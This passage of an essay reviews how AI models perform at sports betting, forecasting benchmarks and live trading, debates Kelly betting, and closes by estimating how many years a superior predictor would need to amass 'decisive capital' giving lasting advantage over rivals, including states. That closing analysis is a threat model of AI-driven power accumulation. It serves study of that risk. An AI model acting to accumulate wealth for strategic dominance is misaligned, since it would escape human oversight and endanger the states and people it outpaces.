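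Other models made their losses worse by sizing bets badly. Nearly all of them discussed Kelly betting in their reasoning, but nine runs used no principled rule for stakes. In seven, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it to place bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly, failed to call it, and in one run accidentally staked £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton.

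Many of the false edges were on newly promoted teams. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the models had no Premier League record for the club. In one run, GLM-5 recognised that its apparent edge on Luton's matches came from this gap and stopped betting on them, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams. Claude Opus 4.6 judged an apparent edge on a Burnley match implausible but followed its forecasting software anyway.

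A single season's profit depends heavily on luck, so Grady and colleagues consulted people who had worked at quantitative betting funds and wrote a rubric of 45 criteria worth 52 points. For example, a model gets one point for full Kelly, two for fractional Kelly, and one for handling promoted teams separately. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 26.5%. A person with two years' experience of football models, given a week for the task, scored 73.1% and made a 5.1% profit. They tested about 260 possible predictors and kept fewer than ten. The profit came from only 39 bets, and the person's own model gave a 38% chance of losing money on them.

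When Grady and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric, its score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers instead did not help. The models could therefore have made better use of the data they had. But the market Grady and colleagues chose was also hard to beat, because Premier League odds are among the most accurate in sport and the bookmaker's margin was 5.3%.

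### Whether AI forecasts add anything to the price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a much wider range of events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms where a market or crowd has already set a probability. In July 2026 the institute reported that a system from Cassi AI was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from forecasting platforms.

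The institute's statistical tests could not distinguish the best AI systems from superforecasters overall, which is better evidence that the systems match superforecasters than that they beat them. The human forecasts dated from 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the institute had to adjust for differences in difficulty. It warned that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

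Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better. It also pointed out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, which matters because a model can look like an accurate forecaster by copying accurate prices.

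A forecast that copies the market price gives a bettor no edge. A forecaster who is less accurate than the price can still make money if the forecasts contain information the price lacks. The bettor can blend the forecasts with the price, as Benter did, and bet when the blend differs from the price. At fair odds, the highest growth rate this allows equals the information the forecast adds to the price.

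*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) used about 371,000 AI forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions to estimate how much better a statistical model predicts outcomes when it uses both the forecast and the price instead of the price alone. For AI models from 2023 to the first half of 2026, the gain was about 0.001 per question in natural-log units, with no sign of improvement over time. For superforecasters it was about 0.09. If these gains are read as growth rates, a bettor would need about 690 contracts to double their money with the AI forecasts and about eight with the superforecasters'.

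Both figures are less certain than they look. Adding even a useless forecast to a statistical model improves the model's fit to past data by about 1/(2n) per question, where n is the number of questions. With 50 questions that is 0.01, ten times the estimate for the AI models, so the estimate depends on how well Vaticinus Research corrected for this bias. The superforecasters' figure comes from one round with 56 market questions. The AI figure mainly describes standard models with simple prompts. Systems that other teams submitted, with search tools and several stages of research, did somewhat better, though Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems itself, calls that difference fragile.

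In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries, including those submitted systems, with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for testing so many entries at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and each would have counted as significantly more accurate if Dominus had tested it alone.

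This comparison uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price that forecasters saw. The due-date price is ten days newer and slightly more accurate, so a forecaster who copied the older price would tend to score a little worse than the market. The newer price is the right comparison for betting, because a bettor has to trade at the current price.

The results for the top two entries are harder to interpret. Dominus argues that these results need no correction, because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. But the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high rank on the same benchmark, so the system's score may still be partly due to luck. The superforecasters' result is more convincing because they were an obvious comparison from the start, although it rests on only 57 questions.

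Dominus also shows how much seeing the market price helps models forecast. ForecastBench runs its standard models with and without the price in the prompt. On the benchmark's index, they score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Answering 50% to every question would score 50, and repeating the price would score 70.9.

Even a clear win on these questions would not translate directly into profit, because only one of the four platforms that supply them, Polymarket, uses real money. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test that used market forecasts of Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In that test, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on trackers of market prices. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did beat the market.

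### Better forecasts than the price

In a larger test, newer models have been more accurate than real-money prices. Gu and colleagues compared 94,453 AI forecasts with the Kalshi and Polymarket prices at the time. Five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt were significantly more accurate than the market by Brier score. These five used Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and, with two different prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models did less well in 2025 on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and market prices (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*). *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models on that benchmark matched the market's accuracy but did not break even.

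Gu and colleagues turn this accuracy into profit with the rule mentioned earlier, which buys or sells contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. To see why it works, suppose the true probability is p, the price is q and the forecast is s, and the bettor buys 2(s − q) contracts, or sells if this is negative. The expected profit is

2(s − q)(p − q) = [(q − p)² − (s − p)²] + (s − q)²

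The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage in accuracy over the market. The last term is the squared disagreement between forecast and price, which is never negative. A more accurate forecaster therefore has a positive expected profit, as long as the extra cost from their own orders moving the price does not exceed the disagreement term. A less accurate forecaster can also profit if the disagreement term is large enough. The forecaster from earlier who says 90% when the truth is 60% and the price is 50 cents has an accuracy term of −0.08 and a disagreement term of 0.16, for an expected profit of 0.08.

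Gu and colleagues also prove that essentially no other rule gives this guarantee. This result matters little for a single yes-or-no contract, because any rule that buys the same side gives the guarantee, including Kelly. Bet sizes matter when an event has several outcomes, or when the forecaster beats the market on average over many events but not on each one. The guarantee covers only average profit. It does not limit drawdowns or ensure that wealth will grow if the bettor reinvests the winnings.

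In simulated trading, the rule earned 39% of the money spent with the best Gemini 3.1 Pro forecasts, 29% with Claude Fable 5 and 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It earned 17% with one version of GPT-5.5, although that version's forecasts were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the prices. The simulation used actual buying and selling prices, but it assumed that the bettor could trade any amount without changing those prices.

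Full Kelly did far worse in the same test. It lost the entire bankroll with 17 of the 18 sets of forecasts and multiplied it about 13-fold with the other. Overestimated edges would explain large losses, but the stakes may also have been wrong. The formula printed in the study divides the gap between forecast and price by 1 − q for every bet, where q is the event's price. That is correct for a bet on the event, but a bet against it requires dividing by q. If an event costs 90 cents and the forecaster puts it at 80%, the correct stake against it is 11% of wealth, while the printed formula gives 100%. The study also allows borrowing when a stake exceeds 100% of wealth, which a correct Kelly stake on such a contract never does. Its results are therefore weak evidence against Kelly betting, and it did not test fractional Kelly.

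Wang and colleagues compared betting rules on a much smaller scale, using 58 trades that their AI agent proposed on Polymarket. Staking $10 on each would have lost 10.7% of the money staked. Staking the same total in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, which is close to the rule proposed by Gu and colleagues, would have lost 55.5%. Discarding 16 of the trades for reasons such as low confidence or thin trading, and betting up to a quarter of the Kelly stake on the rest, would have made 15.9%.

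The large loss is consistent with the theorem, because these forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Betting more where the disagreement is greater helps an accurate forecaster and hurts an inaccurate one. The profit from the remaining 42 trades may be luck.

### Trading with real money

Simulations leave out some costs of trading, and a model tested on past events may have been trained on data that includes the outcomes. Live trading avoids both problems, but most of the published trials have been short. In Alpha Arena, a public contest, the research company Nof1 gives AI models real money to trade without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reviews its first two rounds, both held in late 2025. Wang and colleagues summarise a similar contest, Prediction Arena, in which models traded on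 Kalshi.

| Trial | When | Who traded | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 17 days, October–November 2025 | Six models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | $10,000 each | Two gained 22% and 5%; four lost 31% to 63% |
| Alpha Arena, contracts tracking US technology shares | November–December 2025 | Eight models under four sets of rules | $320,000 in total | 6 of 32 accounts made money; about a third of the total was lost |
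| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | 57 days, published in 2026 | Six leading models | $10,000 each | All lost between 16% and 31% |
| Gu and colleagues, Kalshi | 26 days, April–May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro with a fixed betting rule | $200 | Gained 80% |
| Preseen, Kalshi | Seven months, reported in July 2026 | The company's own forecasting system | $35 | Reached $2 million |

In the first three trials, the models chose their own trades and stakes, and most of them lost money, partly because of trading costs. In the cryptocurrency round, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 238 trades and lost 57%, while Qwen3-Max made 43 and finished first. In the next round, under one set of rules, Qwen traded 1,418 times and Grok 4.20, the best performer overall, traded 158 times. Nof1 found that small changes to a model's instructions could greatly change how often it traded and how much it staked. In Prediction Arena, models often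 ignored written advice about risk, and only limits built into the software restrained them.

These contests were too short to rank the models, because a few leveraged bets on the direction of the market could decide the result. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) shows how misleading raw returns can be. It uses a simulation from Tsinghua University in which ten models traded Chinese shares with the companies' identities hidden. Five models beat the index, and the best gained 85% while the index gained 37%. After returns were adjusted for general characteristics of the shares held, such as size and industry, only Claude Opus 4.7 showed any gain from picking individual shares, and that gain was 0.2%.

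In the Kalshi pilot run by Gu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro supplied the probabilities and a program set the stakes by the proportional rule. The agent filled 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26 in fees and ended with $360.67. Its largest drawdown was $31. One trade concerned whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. The price implied a 66% chance, which the model attributed partly to traders counting an order signed on April 18. The model estimated a 31% chance, so the agent bet that no orders would be signed. The president signed none that week, and the agent made $19.

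The pilot shows that the method can work at real prices and after fees, but not that its edge is reliable. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. Gu and colleagues report a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.35, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.90 to 6.12. But the usual standard error over 26 days is about 3.7, so the ratio is less than one standard error above zero. Gu and colleagues describe the pilot as a test of whether the rule still works in live trading, not proof of a lasting edge.

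Preseen's result is far too large for luck in a few bets to explain. But the company became known because it won, so its result doesn't show how a typical AI trader would do. Its founder's account appears in Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander suggests that speed and volume matter as much as accuracy. A skilled person may need hours to find and analyse a mispriced contract, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week. Preseen's forecasts were not far ahead of the best human ones at the time. Its system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, behind two people, and had dropped to about fortieth partway through the summer tournament.

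Another company, FutureSearch, told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Investors could profitably put far more money into such a strategy than into Kalshi. The founder of Preseen said that rivals with similar systems had begun competing for the remaining profits on Kalshi.

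## Whether a bettor should maximise growth, and what a deadline changes

Preseen's founder started with $35 and could afford to lose all of it. A retired couple betting their life savings on the same forecasts would have good reason to bet a smaller share, even if their money grew more slowly. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that such differences in attitude to risk matter however long the betting goes on, so the Kelly formula can't give the right stake for everyone.

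### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson starts from utility, economists' measure of how much a person values each level of wealth. He assumes that people should choose the bets with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

Samuelson grants that Breiman's theorems are true. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a 1979 essay written almost entirely in words of one syllable, he concedes that a Kelly bettor will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of bets.

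But being ahead almost every time does not guarantee higher average utility, because the average also depends on how bad the rare failures are. If they get worse as fast as they get rarer, a longer series doesn't help. Samuelson had made a similar point in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), about a colleague who refused to risk $100 on a coin toss to win $200 but was willing to take 100 such bets. Samuelson replied that if losing $100 hurts, losing $10,000 must hurt too, and the colleague could lose that much over 100 bets, although the chance is tiny.

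The 60% coin illustrates the objection. Suppose a cautious bettor's utility is −1/w, where w is wealth. This bettor would refuse a fair coin toss that halved their wealth on tails, whatever the prize for heads. At full Kelly on the 60% coin, the average of 1/w never changes, as in the derivation of the drawdown formula, so this bettor values a million tosses no more than not playing at all.

About half of that average comes from runs with no more heads than tails. Fewer than one in 3,000 runs of 300 tosses go that badly, but those that do leave the bettor with at most 22 cents of an original $100. With more tosses, such runs become rarer but their losses become deeper, and the two effects cancel.

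The cautious bettor does best by staking about 10%, and this doesn't rise toward 20% as the series gets longer. If the tosses are independent and the bettor stakes the same fraction each time, the average of 1/w after N tosses is the Nth power of its average after one, so the stake that is best for one toss is best for any number.

The table shows how much guaranteed money this bettor and two others would accept instead of starting with $100 and betting on 300 tosses. One of the others has logarithmic utility, and the other values every dollar equally.

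| Share of wealth staked on each toss | Logarithmic utility | Cautious (−1/w) | Every dollar valued equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | $9,400 | $2,100 | $40,000 |
| 20% | $42,000 | $100 | $12.9 million |
| 100% | nothing | nothing | 5.7 × 10²⁵ dollars |

Each bettor prefers a different row, and the Kelly stake is best only for the one with logarithmic utility. The bettor who values every dollar equally stakes everything, even though avoiding ruin would take 300 heads in a row, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷.

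Less extreme tastes also conflict with Kelly. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) describes Tom, an investor from Samuelson's letters whose utility is the square root of his wealth. Tom can hold cash or a share that is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter of its price. He puts everything into the share because any smaller holding would lower his average utility, even though his growth rate is then zero and his typical wealth never rises.

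### What the Kelly rule guarantees

Ziemba accepts most of this. He says nobody claimed that Kelly betting maximises any utility except the logarithm, and he agrees that no series of bets is long enough to make a Kelly bettor safe. He gives a simulation, run 1,000 times, of a bettor who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14 cents on the dollar. At full Kelly the median run ended with $17,269 and 166 runs ended above $100,000, but 130 lost money and one finished with $18. At half Kelly 46 runs lost money and the worst finished with $145, but only one passed $100,000.

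The theorems still guarantee that the Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead of a slower-growing rival for good. Ziemba quotes Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who thought it "an unobjectionable use of language" to call this doing better in the long run. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life who will spend the money soon need not want it. He also traced the disagreement to what the investor's utility depends on. Over a very long game, the Kelly rule becomes the best choice if utility depends on the growth rate achieved, but it need not if utility depends on final wealth, as Samuelson assumed.

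Thorp uses an example to answer a different complaint, that the Kelly bettor's lead takes too long to appear. A gambler can choose between two coin games, one with an edge of 1% and the other with an edge of 1.1%. With equal stakes, it takes two million bets before the second game is 84% likely to have paid more. Thorp asks whether that makes the choice unimportant.

Whether people want to maximise growth is partly an empirical question, and the two camps reported different answers. Robert Merton and Samuelson wrote in 1974 that few decision makers stay interested in growth rates once they understand the issues, according to Moontower's *Fortune's Formula on The Kelly Criterion*. Thorp said most people he explained the Kelly rule to wanted it. But in his experience most gamblers and investors preferred to stake half the Kelly amount, which is almost exactly the cautious bettor's stake in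 the table, so his experience fits Samuelson's view fairly well.

### Bankman-Fried's case for betting more

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, wanted to bet more than the Kelly stake because he planned to give his money away. *On Kelly and altruism* quotes a Twitter thread in which he considers a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. For someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake is about $10,000, but Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000.

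His reason was that most people get less out of each extra dollar because they spend it on themselves, whereas his money would go to problems such as malaria, which can use billions of dollars. If his utility was the logarithm of his own wealth plus a trillion dollars, it was very nearly linear over any amount he was likely to win.

He stopped short of staking the whole $100,000 because a loss would leave him unable to bet again. That reason fits poorly with valuing every dollar equally. A dollar staked on this bet returns $1,000 on average, so holding back half the money only makes sense if the last $50,000 is worth far more to its owner than later dollars. (He did say only that his utility was "closer to linear".)

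*On Kelly and altruism* argues that he was probably comparing his wealth with the wrong total. Donors who want the total given to charity to grow as fast as possible should consider how much other people are giving, not the cost of the world's problems. For example, if a donor has $100,000 and others have set aside $400,000 for the same cause, the best stake on one toss of the 60% coin is 20% of the combined $500,000, which is all of this donor's money. A donor who supplied most of the total would have to stay close to 20% of their own wealth.

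By January 2022 Bankman-Fried was a large donor, at least within effective altruism, the movement he funded. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), he said that people commonly named him as one of the reasons the movement was no longer short of money. The argument for small donors therefore gave him little reason to exceed Kelly, but he still favoured large risks. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes another interview, in which the host suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for most people but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

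Tyler Cowen, the host of Conversations with Tyler, posed an extreme case to Bankman-Fried: a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox* reproduces the exchange, in which Bankman-Fried's one caveat was that the two worlds must not interact. After 20 rounds, the expected number of Earths is about 1.5, but the chance that any remain is about 1 in 700,000.

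FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. The collapse is poor evidence about how much an honest altruist should bet, because much of the money at risk belonged to other people, whose losses an altruist would also have to count.

### The ergodicity argument

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the argument about utility starts from the wrong average. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many people at one moment equals its average for one person over a long time. Wealth is not ergodic when people keep reinvesting it. In the coin game from his paper with Murray Gell-Mann, for example, average wealth across players rises while each player's wealth shrinks in the long run.

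Peters argues that the first average is irrelevant to a player who cannot share in the winnings of luckier players. Each player lives through a single sequence of tosses, and so should choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest over time. That means maximising the average logarithm of wealth when gains multiply, and average profit when gains add up, as they do for Kelly's gambler with his weekly dollar. The logarithm then comes from the way wealth changes, and the same person can sensibly be cautious in one setting and indifferent to risk in another. On this view, economists need utility functions mainly to correct for having averaged over people instead of over time.

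The argument appeals to people who have no idea what their utility function is. *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* was written by one of them, who does know that they want to be able to repeat their actions without risking ruin.

Economists reply that an expected value makes sense for a single player, without a crowd of parallel ones. The probabilities describe the player's uncertainty about their one future, and utility describes how much they would value each possible outcome. A player's growth rate converges to its long-run value only as the number of tosses grows without bound. After 300 tosses, or even 10,000, a wide range of outcomes is still possible, and the player needs some attitude to that range. Maximising growth means betting like someone with logarithmic utility, and Peters's argument gives the cautious bettor no reason to do that.

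Growth alone is also a poor guide to risk. A bettor who cared only about growth would be almost indifferent between staking 10% and 30% of their wealth on the 60% coin, but most people would strongly prefer the smaller stake.

Repetition by itself does not give a person who values every dollar equally a reason to bet Kelly, because staking everything on each toss gives the highest average wealth over any number of tosses. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* calls the appeal to repeated bets a bad argument for Kelly and says the good arguments depend on logarithmic utility.

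The economists have the stronger argument. Peters is right that average wealth can badly mislead a lone bettor, but a bettor with logarithmic or more cautious utility already avoids that mistake.

### Bold play

Some bettors need a particular sum by a particular date, for instance to buy something before a rival does. If a smaller sum is useless to them and a larger one adds nothing, their utility is 1 when they reach the target in time and 0 otherwise, so they should maximise their chance of reaching it by then.

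Dubins and Savage, the mathematicians whom Breiman credited with noticing the critical fraction, studied this aim in games that favour the house. The best strategy in such games is bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target with one win if that is less. On an American roulette wheel, red comes up 18 times in 38 on average. A gambler who must turn $100 into $200 has a 47% chance of succeeding if he stakes it all on red once. If he bets $1 at a time, his chance is about 1 in 38,000, because the house edge applies to many more bets.

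With the odds in the gambler's favour and no deadline, the advice reverses, and small bets are best. On the 60% coin, $1 bets turn $100 into $200 almost without fail. A deadline forces a compromise between small and large bets. With three tosses to double $100, staking everything on the first gives a 60% chance. Staking $50 first raises the chance to 64.8%, the same as the chance of getting at least two heads in three tosses. If the first bet wins, the gambler has $150 and two chances to win the last $50. If it loses, the gambler has to win two all-in bets in a row. The Kelly stake can't reach $200 in time, because even three wins would produce only $173.

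Thorp gives a more extreme case, in which a gambler wants to multiply their money by 1,024 in ten even-money bets. Staking everything each time has a 0.6% chance of success with the 60% coin, because all ten bets must win. Any other strategy, including Kelly, can't reach that target.

### The best chance of reaching a target in time

For markets in which prices move continuously, Sid Browne's *Reaching goals by a deadline* (1999) gives the strategy with the highest chance of success. That chance is

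N(N⁻¹(w) + S√T)

Here w is present wealth divided by the target discounted at the risk-free rate, S is the Sharpe ratio and T is the number of years left. N(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point x standard deviations above its average, and N⁻¹ is the inverse of N.

Browne connects the problem to digital options, which pay a fixed sum if an asset's price finishes above a set level and nothing otherwise. An investor can reproduce such an option by continually adjusting a holding of the asset. The cost is the payoff times the probability of payment, calculated as if the asset earned no excess return. An investor with a millionth of the target can therefore afford an option that pays the full target with a calculated probability of one in a million. The true probability is higher, because the investor's edge raises the likely final price by S√T standard deviations.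 No other strategy gives the same money a better chance of reaching the target, because the option pays in exactly the outcomes that the edge makes most likely relative to their cost.

For a millionfold gain, N⁻¹(w) is −4.75. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, the best chance of reaching that target is N(−4.75 + 2), or about 0.3%, within one year and N(−4.75 + 4), or about 23%, within four years. The last column of the table uses Thorp's formula for the chance that a full Kelly investor reaches the target at some point before the deadline.

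| Deadline for a millionfold gain, S = 2 | Best possible chance | Chance at full Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3% | 1 in 330 million |
| 2 years | 2.7% | 0.04% |
| 4 years | 23% | 10% |
| 7 years | 70% | 59% |
| 10 years | 94% | 88% |

Gambling for the target helps most when time is short, but even then the chance of success is small. Without any edge, it would be one in a million, whatever the strategy or deadline. A better forecaster has a higher maximum chance of success. The formula depends on S²T, so a Sharpe ratio of 4 gives the same 23% chance in one year as a ratio of 2 gives in four years.

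An investor who follows Browne's strategy finishes with either the whole target or nothing. Over four years, this investor has a 77% chance of losing everything, while a full Kelly investor who started with $1 million would typically have about $3 billion. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends Browne's approach to investors who also care how far short of the target they fall.

The strategy's stakes depend on the target and the time left. For a millionfold gain in a year at S = 2, the investor starts by betting about 2.5 times Kelly, which would shrink their wealth if they kept it up. With four years to go, they start at about 1.2 times Kelly. In both cases, they bet less once the target is close, and more and more if the deadline approaches with the target still far away.

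A bettor with a modest target and a deadline can do better by staking less than the Kelly fraction. Thorp considers a bettor who wants to double their money within 10,000 tosses of a 51% coin. Staking the Kelly fraction of 2% until the money doubles gives a 92% chance of success. Browne's strategy starts by staking about 0.8% of wealth, and his formula puts its chance of success at nearly 98%.

Limits on borrowing can rule out the early millionfold gain. For the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and 10% volatility, full Kelly requires leverage of 20, and Browne's one-year plan would start with leverage of about 50. With leverage capped at 5, a millionfold gain within four years would require a result ten standard deviations above the average. Buying options or long-shot contracts could avoid the cap, but only if other traders would sell enough of them at fair prices.

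## How long a superior predictor would need to build decisive capital

A predictor without a deadline still has to wait for its money to compound. If its wealth grows at a rate of g per year, the average time it needs to reach a target is

T = ln(target/start)/g

To turn $1 million into $1 trillion, a predictor has to multiply its wealth by a million, which raises the natural logarithm of its wealth by 13.8. If that logarithm grows by 2 a year, this takes 6.9 years. This calculation counts only trading profits, not money the predictor raises from investors or earns in other ways.

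### How much money would be decisive

Decisive capital is enough wealth to give its owner a lasting strategic advantage over rivals, including states. Nobody knows how much that is, so any dollar figure is an assumption. A trillion dollars is a convenient figure because it is close to the annual spending of the largest military and to the combined annual spending of the biggest builders of AI infrastructure.

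Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together plan to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Several banks expect AI-related investment to reach $1 trillion in 2027. A predictor with a trillion dollars could match that for one year, but these companies expect to keep spending, and they already have the engineers and data centres. A newcomer might also be unable to buy that many chips at current prices.

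The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, and China spent an estimated $336 billion (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026). A trillion-dollar fortune is therefore only slightly more than one year of American military spending. That spending adds to weapons, bases and alliances built up over decades, and a state can also tax its citizens and freeze a private fortune. But China is a strategic rival to the United States on about a third of the American military budget, so a trillion dollars may be more than enough to be decisive.

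The third yardstick is the world's financial wealth, which BCG's *Global Wealth Report* (2026) puts at $333 trillion in 2025. Net wealth, which includes property and other real assets, was $550 trillion. *US households hold record wealth, but AI poses a $27 trillion risk* (Randall, 2026) cites an Allianz estimate of about $300 trillion for households' financial assets. A trillion dollars is 0.3% of BCG's financial total. If dominance requires a tenth of that total, the target is $33 trillion. However, no particular share guarantees control, and controlling stakes in a few important companies might matter more than a tenth of the world's financial wealth.

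The benchmarks also grow. BCG reports that financial wealth grew by 10.7% in 2025. If the target kept growing at that rate, a predictor growing at 2 a year would need 7.3 years to reach it instead of 6.9, and one growing at 0.5 a year would need about 35 years instead of 28.

### If markets could absorb any amount

Suppose the predictor can trade any amount without moving prices, can borrow freely and never loses its edge. Its growth rate at full Kelly is then S²/2, ignoring the risk-free rate. Half Kelly gives three-quarters of that. The table shows the average number of years to reach $1 trillion.

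| Sharpe ratio | From $1 million, full Kelly | From $1 million, half Kelly | From $1 billion, full Kelly | From $1 billion, half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6 | 36.8 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Doubling the Sharpe ratio lets a bettor reach a trillion dollars in a quarter of the time. Starting with a billion dollars instead of a million only halves the time, because each thousandfold increase takes the same number of doublings.

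For comparison, an investor with no forecasting skill would need about 80 years to build decisive capital from $1 million, if the results of a simulation by Brockwell continued. The simulated investor held American shares and Treasury bonds at full Kelly from 2001 to 2021, with interest-free loans and a mix chosen in hindsight. Their wealth grew at a rate of 0.172 a year, but fell by 90% between December 2007 and March 2009.

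At its past growth rate before fees, Renaissance's Medallion fund would turn $1 million into $1 trillion in 28 years. With full Kelly betting at the fund's estimated Sharpe ratio, this would take 3.7 years. Brockwell inferred the fund's low leverage from its yearly returns alone, so the leverage estimate can't show whether Renaissance was being cautious or had no good trades left for additional money.

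Luck makes a large difference to all these times. After 6.9 years at a Sharpe ratio of 2, the standard deviation of log wealth at full Kelly is 2 × √6.9, or about 5.26, which corresponds to a factor of about 190 in wealth. About two-thirds of predictors who started with $1 million would have between $5 billion and $190 trillion by then. The upper figure is more than half of the world's financial wealth, so markets could not absorb trades as large as such a predictor would want to make.

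The factor of 190 is the same for every Sharpe ratio in the table because a higher ratio makes wealth swing more each year but also reduces the number of years the predictor needs to reach the target. Half Kelly reduces the factor to about 21, even though the predictor needs a third more time. At a Sharpe ratio of 2, the time to reach the target averages 6.9 years at full Kelly, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 years, and 9.2 years at half Kelly, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 years.

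### When profits stop growing with wealth

The profit available from a mispriced asset is limited, however much money the predictor has. Suppose a share is 4% too cheap, and each $1 billion of buying closes one percentage point of the gap. The predictor should buy $4 billion worth, at which point the price is right. The return falls from 4% on the first dollar to zero on the last, so it averages 2%, and the total profit is $80 million.

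Making $10 billion a year would take 125 such opportunities. Larger errors are worth disproportionately more. If the share were 8% too cheap, the predictor could buy twice as much at twice the average margin and make $320 million. A predictor that can find larger errors than other traders can therefore has a higher limit on its yearly profit and grows faster while its capital is small.

The simplest way to include this limit is to cap yearly profit at some amount C. Wealth then grows exponentially until g times wealth equals C, and in a straight line after that. A trillion dollars takes 100 years at $10 billion a year and 10 years at $100 billion a year, plus the time needed to reach the cap. Ignoring luck, the total is

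T = target/C + [ln(C/(g × start)) − 1]/g

as long as the cap takes effect before the predictor reaches the target. For example, at a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a cap of $100 billion, a full Kelly predictor takes 5.4 years to grow from $1 million to $50 billion. The remaining $950 billion takes another 9.5 years.

| Cap on yearly profit | Years from $1 million to $1 trillion, S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
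| $10 billion | 118 | 104 | 101 |
| $100 billion | 32 | 15 | 11 |
| $1 trillion | 28 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| None | 28 | 6.9 | 1.7 |

With a cap of $10 billion, doubling the Sharpe ratio from 2 to 4 saves only three years out of 104, unless the better forecasts also raise the cap.

These times assume that accumulated profits earn nothing. If they earned 5% a year, the predictor would need about 36 years instead of 100 at $10 billion a year, and about eight instead of 10 at $100 billion a year. A very rich predictor with few good trades left would get much of its growth from ordinary investment, as other rich investors do. The yardsticks would also rise during that time.

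The revenue of the largest trading firms gives a sense of what a realistic cap might be. Jane Street took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, a Wall Street record, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). At that rate it would need about 25 years to take in a trillion dollars, before costs. Some of its 2025 profit came from stakes in private companies that had risen in value. Citadel Securities, one of its main competitors, had revenue of about $12.2 billion, according to a Reuters report by Sen (2026).

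A cap of $100 billion would let a single predictor earn nearly as much as all trading firms other than banks, whose combined 2025 revenue was $114 billion according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). The largest gain by a hedge fund in any year was the $18.9 billion that TCI made for its investors in 2025, Institutional Investor reported. The 20 most successful managers have together made $969.8 billion since they started, according to estimates in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*.

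All hedge funds together made $543 billion in 2025, but much of that came from rising markets and needed no special skill. These records don't set an upper limit for a better predictor, since they cover only the profits that existing traders have found. They do suggest that a predictor would have to find far more profit than today's traders do to reach a cap of $1 trillion a year.

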